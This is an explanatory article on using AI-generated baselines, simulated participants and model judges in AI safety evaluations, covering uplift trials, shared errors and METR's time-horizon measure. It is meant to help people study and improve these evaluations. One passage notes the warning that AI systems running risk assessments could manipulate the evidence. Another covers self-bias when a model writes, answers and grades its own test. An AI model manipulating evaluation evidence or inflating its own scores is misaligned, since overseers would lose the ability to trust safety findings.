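# Model-generated baselines in AI safety evaluations

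## What a baseline is and why evaluators ask models to supply it

Safety evaluations are tests that developers, governments and outside researchers run on AI systems to find out whether they could do serious harm. Many measure what difference a system makes, for instance whether people who have it can do something dangerous that they could not have done otherwise. To measure this, evaluators need a baseline, which is a figure for what would have happened without the system. They usually get one by measuring people, but increasingly they use AI models to estimate how people would have performed, to stand in for the people, or to write the test itself.

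*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Its three core tasks together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people who could consult leading AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the ordinary internet but no AI. The first figure is hard to interpret without the second. Someone who saw only the first, and assumed that novices cannot do such work at all, would conclude that AI had enabled four people to do something dangerous. Similarly, the 68.8% success rate with AI on the easiest task, keeping a cell culture alive, would look more alarming without the 55.3% rate in the other group.

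### Uplift and the control arm

The 76 people without AI formed the control arm, the group in a trial that does not get the system under test. Their results estimate the counterfactual baseline, the outcome that would have occurred without the system. Uplift is the difference in human performance with and without access to the system. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word is something of a misnomer, because uplift can be zero or negative.

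Statisticians write this in terms of two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is the result if the person gets the AI system, and Y(0) is the result if the person does not. In the laboratory trial, Y would be 1 for someone who completes the tasks and 0 for someone who fails. The effect on one person is Y(1) − Y(0). The uplift in a population is the difference between the two averages, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

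No person can supply both numbers. A novice who has spent eight weeks at the bench with an AI system is no longer a novice, so a second run without it would start from a different place, and nobody can do both runs at once. Random assignment solves this problem for averages but not for individuals. If chance alone decides who goes into the control arm, the people there should not differ systematically from the rest, and their mean result estimates E[Y(0)] for everyone. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 participants completed the task with AI and 5 of 76 without it, an estimated uplift of about −1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with an AI that cuts the completion rate to about a quarter or one that multiplies it by about two and a half.

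Asking the participants would not have filled the gap. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

"Without the AI system" also doesn't specify what people have instead. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees described some control groups that had only basic internet search and others that could consult human experts. Each choice gives a different Y(0), and so a different uplift for the same system. Paskov and colleagues reserve "baseline" for a reference point that allows comparison across studies or over time, and call the comparison group within one study the control condition. Other writers use "baseline" for both.

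### Three kinds of model-generated baseline

A model-generated baseline is one that an AI model produces in place of a measurement. The simplest kind is an estimate of human performance. Suppose an engineer using an AI assistant fixes a bug in forty minutes. Nobody is going to repeat the work without the assistant just to compare times, so a model reads the record of the work and estimates that the fix would have taken three hours unaided. This estimate is the baseline, and the claimed saving of two hours and twenty minutes depends on it.

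The second kind replaces the person with a simulated participant, which is an AI model prompted or trained to respond as a given kind of person would. For example, an evaluator with no control arm might instruct a model to work as a second-year student with a search engine and no AI help, run it five hundred times, and treat the share of successes as E[Y(0)].

The third kind is a test set that a model has written. An evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot encourages false beliefs might have another model write a thousand messages of the sort users send, and then count the bad replies. The evaluator wants the average rate of bad replies over P, the mix of situations the chatbot meets in ordinary use, but has no fair sample of P and instead uses Q, a mix the other model invented. Although no human performance is involved, Q serves as a baseline because, like a model-generated control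 arm, it replaces a part of the comparison that nobody has observed. The measured rate will probably be too low if Q consists of crude traps that the chatbot detects, and it will be too high if Q is heavy with rare provocations.

Up to three models take part in such an evaluation. The generator produces the baseline or the test items, the subject model is the one being evaluated, and a judge scores answers, transcripts or the difficulty of tasks. One model can fill two or all three of these roles. Evaluators began using model judges early, at first to back up human graders. In the study behind OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), one biosecurity expert graded the participants' answers, a second expert confirmed the grades, and a model then checked them.

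### Comparisons in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI's GPT-4 study had 50 biology experts and 50 students, and half of each group worked with the internet alone. OpenAI included this comparison because one of its design principles was to measure the risk from an AI system as the improvement it brings over existing resources. Accuracy was higher with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

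Leading developers now apply the same principle in the documents that set their capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a baseline helps decide which risks the company tracks. One criterion is that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, defines its risk tiers in similar terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes comparisons, though not for every threshold.

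| Threshold | What the developer compares with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: help for novices with known biological or chemical threats ("High") | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: AI self-improvement ("High") | The company's own researchers as of 2024 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk (Tier 1, the lowest) | Public information or search engines |
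| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | The pace of progress without significant AI contributions |
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical or biological weapons | None named; the test is whether the model can "significantly help" |

Some thresholds need no baseline. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed the company's Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Evaluators can check that directly, without estimating how well people would have done without Astra.

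When an evaluation does include a comparison, the baseline's date matters. A fixed year guards against what a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem, in which evaluators compare each new model only with the tools available at the time and can miss a large rise in capability made up of small steps. The drawback is that researchers can't recruit a control group from a past year such as 2021. The nearest substitute is a group of present-day people whose AI tools have been taken away, but they may have learned their subject with AI or lost the habit of working without it.

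The difficulty is worse for AI research because a company has only one history to observe. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for the company to observe or expect progress at double the baseline rate, with AI plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a 9-fold gain, so a doubled year brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The bar depends on the baseline estimate, and an evaluator who put the normal year at 6-fold would count a 36-fold gain as a doubling.

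*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026. The company said it based the finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so no control arm could have settled the matter. In a document from the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

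### The case for using models

Human baselines are expensive. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, and had four successes in one arm and five in the other. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 320 people in each arm, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate. Few studies are near that size. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. OpenAI looked for ways to cut the cost of its 2024 study and found most of it unavoidable because of security and the participants' time. Running a simulated participant 500 more times costs very little by comparison.

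Human studies are also slow. The laboratory trial tested the models of June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues complained that if a reviewer asks how a newer model would have done, the researchers have to recruit a new group of people. OpenAI cites its increasingly frequent releases as a reason to rely on evaluations that scale, validated by occasional deeper studies. Evaluators can rerun a model-generated baseline overnight, and for every version of a model during training, when a warning is most useful.

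Each time a developer repeats a study of biological threats with human participants, a new group of people also learns more about making them. OpenAI kept its sample small partly for this reason. It screened participants for criminal records, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and built each task around a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers. Using simulated participants avoids teaching a new group. They might also represent people whom no study can enlist. Evaluators are often interested in malicious, highly capable people, but researchers use students or professionals instead, whose motives are different.

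Control arms are getting harder to fill as well. AI is now part of ordinary work and study, and some software developers decline to join studies that might require them to work without it. Those who agree may use AI anyway. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group can seldom get the drug. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on participants' laptops and on the network, and cut off email and messaging, yet 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasionally using AI tools. Such lapses move the measured baseline towards the result with AI, so a human control arm is also an imperfect standard.

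The argument is stronger for comparisons that developers tie to a past year, because nobody can now measure what a novice would have managed with the tools of 2021, or how fast a company's research would have moved without AI. These baselines have to be estimated, and a model that has processed thousands of records of unaided work might do this better than a panel of experts relying on memory, though that would need to be tested. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed were more cautious. One suggested using AI agents in pilot studies to find badly designed tasks before people attempt them, and Paskov and colleagues recommend agents only as a complement to human participants.

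The central worry is that the models used to carry out an evaluation may share the faults of the model being evaluated. Language models learn from much the same text, and the generator, the subject model and the judge may come from one company or even be the same model. Suppose that written protocols leave out a skill that laboratory workers learn only by practice. The subject model gives advice that omits it. The judge, trained on the same protocols, rates the advice as complete, and the generator, asked how novices would do with only those protocols, predicts success where real novices would fail. Because the three outputs agree, nothing prompts the evaluator to look further. This is a shared error, meaning that two models err in the same direction on the same items. The gap between text and practice is real. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biology, yet the models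 in the trial by Hong and colleagues often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Anthropic also warns that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, they could manipulate the evidence.

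## What must hold for a generated baseline to stand in for a real one

How much harm a shared error does depends on some simple arithmetic. An evaluator who measures uplift subtracts the baseline from the result with AI, so any error in the baseline passes into the answer with its sign reversed. If the generated baseline is E[Y(0)] + b, where b is its average error, the evaluator computes

E[Y(1)] − (E[Y(0)] + b) = true uplift − b.

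Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the AI system and 5% would complete it without the system. A simulated control arm with a success rate of 12% is 7 points too high, so a real gain of 5 points looks like a loss of 2. In a safety evaluation, an error in this direction hides a danger, while a baseline that is too low raises a false alarm. Running the simulation 50,000 times instead of 500 doesn't correct the error, because the extra runs only narrow the confidence interval around 12%.

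The error is multiplicative for ratios. If the generated baseline is c times the true one, the estimated ratio is the true ratio divided by c. Here c is 12/5 = 2.4, so a true doubling of the success rate appears as 2/2.4 = 0.83. Ratios are especially sensitive to baseline error when few people succeed unaided, as one would expect with dangerous tasks. A generated baseline of 2% instead of the true 1% shifts the difference by only one percentage point but halves the ratio.

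Simulating both arms gives the right uplift only if the errors in the two arms are equal. With an error of b₁ in the AI arm and b₀ in the control arm, the estimate is the true uplift + b₁ − b₀. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out a model by Perkowski that shows which errors cancel. If a simulator misjudges a particular person by the same amount in both arms, that error cancels in the subtraction, but a tendency to favour one arm does not. Equal errors still distort the ratio between the arms. If the true rates are 10% and 5% and both simulated rates are 7 points too high, the evaluator sees 17% and 12%, which gives the right difference but a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2.

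One reason to expect unequal errors is that the treatment can change who the model simulates. Participants in a real trial exist before the treatment does, but a language model starts from a short description of a person and infers the rest from its context, which includes the treatment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. The model may play him as a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms and as someone less active if the coach keeps to generalities, so the two arms contain different people. In an uplift study, the model might likewise play a novice as more capable to begin with when the assistant is an expert. Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated people about traits that no treatment could change, such as race, and comparing the answers between arms.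 They found that describing each person more fully reduced these unintended differences when the added details were relevant to the treatment and the outcome, but less relevant details sometimes increased them.

If real people use the AI and only the control arm is simulated, the simulation's error affects just one arm, so it can't cancel out when the arms are compared. Medicine has a similar design, the externally controlled trial, which compares treated patients with a group from outside the study, though that group still consists of real patients. According to *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials*, the main concern is that the two groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome.

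### Conditions for substitution

A generated baseline can replace a measured one without correction only if three conditions hold. First, the baseline must be a definite quantity. Let D be a full description of the people, the task, the time allowed and the tools available. The target is E[Y(0) | D], and the generator has to work from the same D. An instruction to "act as a novice with internet access" leaves open how much laboratory experience the novice has, whether eight hours or eight weeks are available, and whether the search engine shows AI summaries. Each reading has its own success rate. This is a matter of construct validity, which Paskov and colleagues define as how well what a study does corresponds to the abstract things it is meant to measure. One of their interviewees pointed out that a misuse study has to pick one pathway, and that finding no uplift there does not rule out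 uplift on others, which is also true of a simulated study.

The generated outcome, written Ŷ(0), must also match the real one on average within every group g that matters to the decision:

E[Ŷ(0) | D, g] = E[Y(0) | D, g].

A generated baseline must match the real one for each group the evaluator cares about, not just on average. If a simulator overestimates novices' scores by 6 points and underestimates trained biologists' scores by 6, its average will be correct for a sample split evenly between them, but its baseline for novices will be 6 points too high. Even when most individual predictions are right, errors related to the variable under study can bias the results. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but its few errors were related to that variable. An estimate built on its labels had a bias of about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals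 contained the true value only about 40% of the time. If the errors differ systematically between the arms of a trial, the study loses internal validity, because the difference between the arms no longer isolates the effect of the AI.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that give realistic responses are more likely to estimate treatment effects accurately. They had three small models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models predicted people's answers about as well as ordinary regressions did, but their errors on treatment effects were twice as large as the regressions'. Across countries, the rank correlation between realism and accuracy on treatment effects was only 0.10. Evidence that simulated novices sound and score like real ones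 therefore doesn't establish that they respond to an AI assistant as real novices would.

The remaining condition is transportability. The error must stay the same when the evaluator moves from cases that somebody has checked to new tasks, people or models:

b(g, checked cases) = b(g, new cases).

External validity covers whether any finding holds beyond the people and settings of the original study. Transportability is a narrower term, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, use for a licence to carry causal effects found in experiments over to a population where researchers can only observe. A generated baseline needs a similar licence to carry its error over from the checked cases to the unchecked ones. If the error carries over and was zero in the checked cases, it is zero in the unchecked ones too. If it was 7 points, the evaluator can subtract it, which is the idea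 behind correcting a simulation with a small human sample.

A simulator with a good record on past cases can still produce a wrong baseline. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, argues that a simulator's accuracy on one observed arm of a study lends credibility to its output for the other arm only if it works about equally well under both conditions. Laudy adds a penalty for this extrapolation, which is larger when the treatment is unlike anything in the simulator's training. Small errors can also add up. If each simulated success rate is accurate to within 5 points, the estimated uplift can still be wrong by 10, twice the true uplift in the example above.

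Some simulated results cannot be checked against real data. If 10% of people succeed with the AI and 5% succeed without it, the share whom the AI turns from failure to success could be anywhere from 5% to 10%, depending on how many of those who would succeed unaided also succeed with the AI. A simulator that simulates each person both with and without the AI will produce an exact figure, but no data exist to test it because each real person is observed in only one of the two conditions.

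The check can mislead if the model has already seen the answers. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) call this training leakage. A generator that gives 6.6% for the control arm of the trial by Hong and colleagues may have the published result in its training data, in which case its answer would not show how it would do on an unpublished trial. Developers of the largest models rarely disclose their training data, so the safest test cases are ones newer than the model. Another method, described by Hullman and colleagues, is to list all the tasks of interest and collect human results on a random sample of them. Accuracy on the sample then estimates accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised part of it.

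If some human data exist, conditions weaker than exact matching can be enough. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat the model's output as a surrogate, an indirect measure that may be on the wrong scale. This requires two assumptions. First, given a person's characteristics and the surrogate, the arm the person was in must add no information about the real outcome. Second, the relation between surrogate and outcome must be the same in the simulated sample as in the human sample used to estimate it. In an archive of tests from the website Upworthy, raw model outputs recovered 39% of the human effect, and a conversion learned from human data closed the gap. Persson and colleagues still regard such a test as correct only by assumption, whereas a trial with people is correct by design. They add that the assumptions are hardest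 to justify where simulation is most promising.

This is awkward for safety evaluations, where generated baselines are most attractive for groups that nobody can recruit, such as malicious experts or the novices of 2021. Hullman and colleagues remark that a researcher who could be confident that the model's errors didn't change the estimate would no longer need the simulation. Without a human sample, the case for using a generated baseline depends entirely on transportability from other groups.

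The same conditions apply to a test set written by a model, with situations in place of people. Suppose that 1% of the messages a chatbot receives come from users in a mental-health crisis, and that it answers 20% of those messages badly and 1% of all others badly. The true rate of bad replies is 1.2%. If 10% of the messages in the generated test come from users in crisis, the measured rate is 2.9%. An evaluator who knows the real shares can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if the generated crisis messages get bad replies as often as real ones do.

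### Three routes to circularity

So far b has come from the generator alone. It is harder to deal with when it depends on the system under test, which can happen in three ways.

The clearest failure is when one model writes the questions, supplies the answer key and takes the test. It can then score close to 100% no matter how many of its answers are wrong. It may also leave out topics it doesn't know exist. Experiments have measured the resulting self-bias, which is the extra score a model gets on tests written or graded by itself or a closely related model.

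Using different models removes the problem only if their errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when the models share training text and some developers train their models on the outputs of others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These models are all old now, but if agreement rises with accuracy, there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

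Even an unrelated generator can introduce circularity if it sees the AI's output before it estimates what a person would have done. In the earlier example of the engineer's bug fix, the record shows where the bug was and which change repaired it, but not the wrong turns an unaided engineer would have taken, so a model that reads it may underestimate the unaided time. A long and elaborate transcript could have the opposite effect by making an easy job look hard. The evaluator wants E[Y(0) | task] but gets E[Y(0) | task, AI output]. This resembles the mechanism Lin and colleagues describe, in which later material in the context changes what should have been a fixed starting point. Showing the generator only the task description prevents this problem, but also hides what the job turned out to involve.

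### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

A natural response to doubts about one generator is to ask several and average their answers. Let k models have errors with variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and divides by k²:

[k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s²[r + (1 − r)/k].

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the same formula for panels of model judges. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and four models cut the variance to 0.25s². If r is 0.6, four models cut it only to 0.7s², and no number of models can bring it below 0.6s².

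Dividing s² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent models the panel is equivalent to, k/[1 + (k − 1)r]. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this number for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The reference answers came from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could raise that to at most about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

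In other tests, a majority vote was less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best of them. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option and outvote the right answer.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above their usual rate. But if their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong.

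Choosing models from different makers helps less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%. In tests that used the models' internal activity to read their verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, false agreement rose slightly. The error rates mattered as much as the correlation,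 so a more accurate second model may be a better choice than one from a different maker.

The formula for the average describes scatter but leaves out any bias that all the models share. If every model puts the baseline 7 points too high, so does their average, for any k and any r. If the true value is 5%, four models that answer 11%, 12%, 12% and 13% agree closely but are all far too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that the answers alone can't reveal a shared bias, by shifting the truth by some amount and every model's error by the same amount in the other direction, which leaves all the outputs unchanged. A true rate of 5% with a shared error of 7 points produces the same four answers as a true rate of 12% with no shared error. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the panel, such as human results.

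These correlations come from questions with known answers, so r could be lower or higher for models' guesses about human performance. The argument about common bias holds whatever r is.

### When shared error does no harm

Not every decision needs an accurate baseline. Suppose the estimated uplift is 40 points, and an evaluator has good grounds to think that b is no larger than 10 points in either direction. The true uplift is then at least 30 points, so if the threshold for concern is 15, b doesn't change the decision. Sometimes the result with AI is enough to decide without any baseline. If only 2% of novices succeed with the system, it cannot have raised their success rate by more than 2 points, because the rate without it can't be below zero.

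Rankings tolerate even larger errors in the baseline. If an evaluator subtracts the same baseline from the results of two AI systems, the difference between them stays the same, however wrong the baseline is. A constant error doesn't change a trend either. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) finds that simulated subjects often get the direction of an effect right while misjudging its size, and recommends using them to choose which treatments to test on people. Predicting the direction works less well for small effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller ones.

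The error cancels only if it is constant, and it can vary in several ways. A developer may update the generator between two evaluations, in which case the trend partly reflects the update. If the generator sees each system's output, each system gets its own baseline and the errors don't cancel. When models act as judges, the error can depend on the ability of the model being judged. Kim and colleagues found that judge models that graded by their own answers overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, which makes a real gap between two systems look smaller.

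Safety thresholds mostly concern levels, such as whether a system gives novices significant help, so a ranking seldom shows whether a threshold has been crossed. Shared error is hardest to dismiss when the finding is that a system gives no meaningful uplift, which is the finding a developer would most like to report. The hypothesized effect is then close to zero, so the error cannot be small relative to it. The evaluator has to show that the error is small relative to the threshold, which requires evidence about real people. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) would let calibrated model estimates replace human averages in many standard tests, including tests of whether two conditions are equivalent, but it excludes safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation.

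## Human working time estimated by models and checked against records

Companies often record how long a job takes, so working time is one of the easier human baselines to test a model on. Evaluators mainly use it to calculate how much time an AI system saves, as in the earlier bug-fix example, or to sort tasks by length and find out how long a task the system can finish by itself. Both figures bear on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each set a safety threshold for that speedup.

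### Claude's estimates against tracked software work

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service. Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI and how long the user took with it. The estimated times without AI averaged about 90 minutes, and the estimated time saving was about 80%. Claude therefore both generated the baseline and was the model being evaluated.

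The saving is very sensitive to that baseline. If a task takes 18 minutes with Claude, the saving is 80% if it would have taken 90 minutes unaided, 60% if it would have taken 45, and 25% if it would have taken 24. Anthropic acknowledges that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, and lists results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and below zero. Those trials may have tested weaker models, but the conversations also leave out work people do elsewhere, such as checking and correcting Claude's answers.

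In one of two checks on the estimates, Anthropic varied the wording of the instructions, for example by asking about an "employee with appropriate skills" or a "skilled professional". Across 1,800 conversations, the estimates from different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. The wording therefore matters little, but this check doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a model that always doubled the true time would do equally well.

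The more informative check used 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects, each with a developer's estimate of the time needed and the time the work actually took. The tickets form a calibration sample, a set of cases with both a real human outcome and a model-generated one.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
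| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten examples with actual times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation measures how well an estimator orders tasks by length. Claude came close to the developers on this measure, although they knew the code and Claude saw only the ticket's title and description. The logarithmic correlation also reflects how many times longer one task is than another, and on it Claude falls further behind the developers. Squaring this correlation shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in logarithmic times and Claude's for about 21%.

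Neither correlation can reveal a constant error. If Claude tripled all its estimates, both correlations would stay the same, but every saving would look larger. Anthropic also examined the errors directly and found that Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones and tended to overestimate overall. It concluded that the estimates are useful for comparing tasks or following changes over time, which is a weaker claim than that the 80% figure is correct.

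The check also differs from the main study, in which Claude read whole conversations. These contain more information than a ticket, but they also show the AI's work, which risks making the estimates circular. Many of the conversations were also not about software. For example, Claude estimated that some curriculum-writing tasks, which users finished in 11 minutes, would have taken 4.5 hours without AI. Anthropic had no tracked hours from teachers, so relying on the 4.5-hour estimate means assuming that Claude makes similar errors on lesson planning and software tickets.

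Errors in these time estimates can carry over into large economic claims. Anthropic calculated that if everyone in the US adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of unaided to aided time. For a task with an 80% time saving, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is 1.61. If the estimated unaided time is double the true time, the true ratio is 2.5 and its logarithm is 0.92, so the gain from that task is 43% smaller.

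### A model judge for coding transcripts

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tried a similar method on its own staff in early 2026, because trials that require people to work without AI were becoming more expensive. It collected 5,305 transcripts that seven technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, a programming agent. One model summarised each transcript but kept the code changes. A second model, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed for the successful part of the work. METR instructed GPT-5 to leave out failed attempts, abandoned work and the effort of setting up agents.

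METR measured the time people had spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. It then divided the judge's estimate by this time. The resulting factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. Some of these factors may be too high, because a window without a message counts as no work even if the person spent it reading the agent's code.

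METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The judge's estimates were on average within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human ones, with a logarithmic correlation of 0.83, and most were higher.

Those 34 labels are themselves estimates, because nobody repeated the work without AI while being timed. METR compares its 0.83 with the 0.67 for developers and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude on Anthropic's tickets, but METR's figure measures agreement with the staff's estimates, not with recorded time as the ticket figures do. The staff and the judge had also both seen how each problem was solved, so they could have made the same error by overlooking the same false starts.

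METR also found that, for one staff member, lines of code committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates. This may be partly because the judge could see the code changes and gave longer ones longer times. METR also asked several people at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them. Every answer was below METR's point estimate, and most were below its 90% confidence interval.

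METR thinks the judge probably overestimates the speed-up. The judge tends to count a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining, and it misses cases where a later session undoes the work. Staff also mostly do jobs they specialise in, which they finish faster than a generic experienced engineer would. METR therefore treats the factors as a soft upper bound, accurate enough to distinguish no speed-up from a 10-fold or 100-fold one. An error of 2 to 3 times would not change that conclusion, but it would matter a great deal when judging whether work had become twice as fast.

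### Measured and estimated times in METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure also depends on human working time. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is to estimate how long a human expert takes on each task and then fit a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

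p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A system with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

Where possible, METR measures t by timing people on the task and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If nobody tried the task or nobody completed it, a researcher estimates t, sometimes after consulting an expert. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable measurement. An evaluator who replaced these human estimates with a model's would face the same difficulties.

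The share of tasks with estimated rather than measured human times is much higher among long tasks, which matter most for evaluating the strongest systems. In METR's January 2026 version of its test, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, compared with 6 of 14 in the earlier version.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that, on tasks with both researchers' estimates and timed attempts, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, as judged from the timed attempts. Single timed attempts were not much more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about 3, though averaging several attempts reduces the error.

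This scatter makes the horizons of the strongest systems come out too long, because the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated. METR tried to measure the effect by adding noise to the human times, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The result suggested that the horizons of leading models should be about 30% shorter, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

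METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cautioned against taking that figure literally, partly because the times for long tasks were guessed.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect, changing the horizons by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

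ErnestScribbler also tried accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them. How much weight the failures deserve is unclear. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on how often people succeed because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. An attempt abandoned out of boredom is poor evidence of how long the task takes.

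Time horizons would be hard to interpret even if the human times were exact. Nguyen and Fithian compared the human time for each task with its difficulty for 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time across most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold gains. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern found so far will continue for tasks longer than those METR now has.

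METR's November 2026 update added tasks that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers "difficulty estimation and baselining" together in an appendix, which suggests that METR still mixes estimates with measurements. Timing someone on one of the added tasks could take days of skilled work per attempt, so the top of the scale probably depends on estimates at least as much as before.

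### How errors in human time distort a trend

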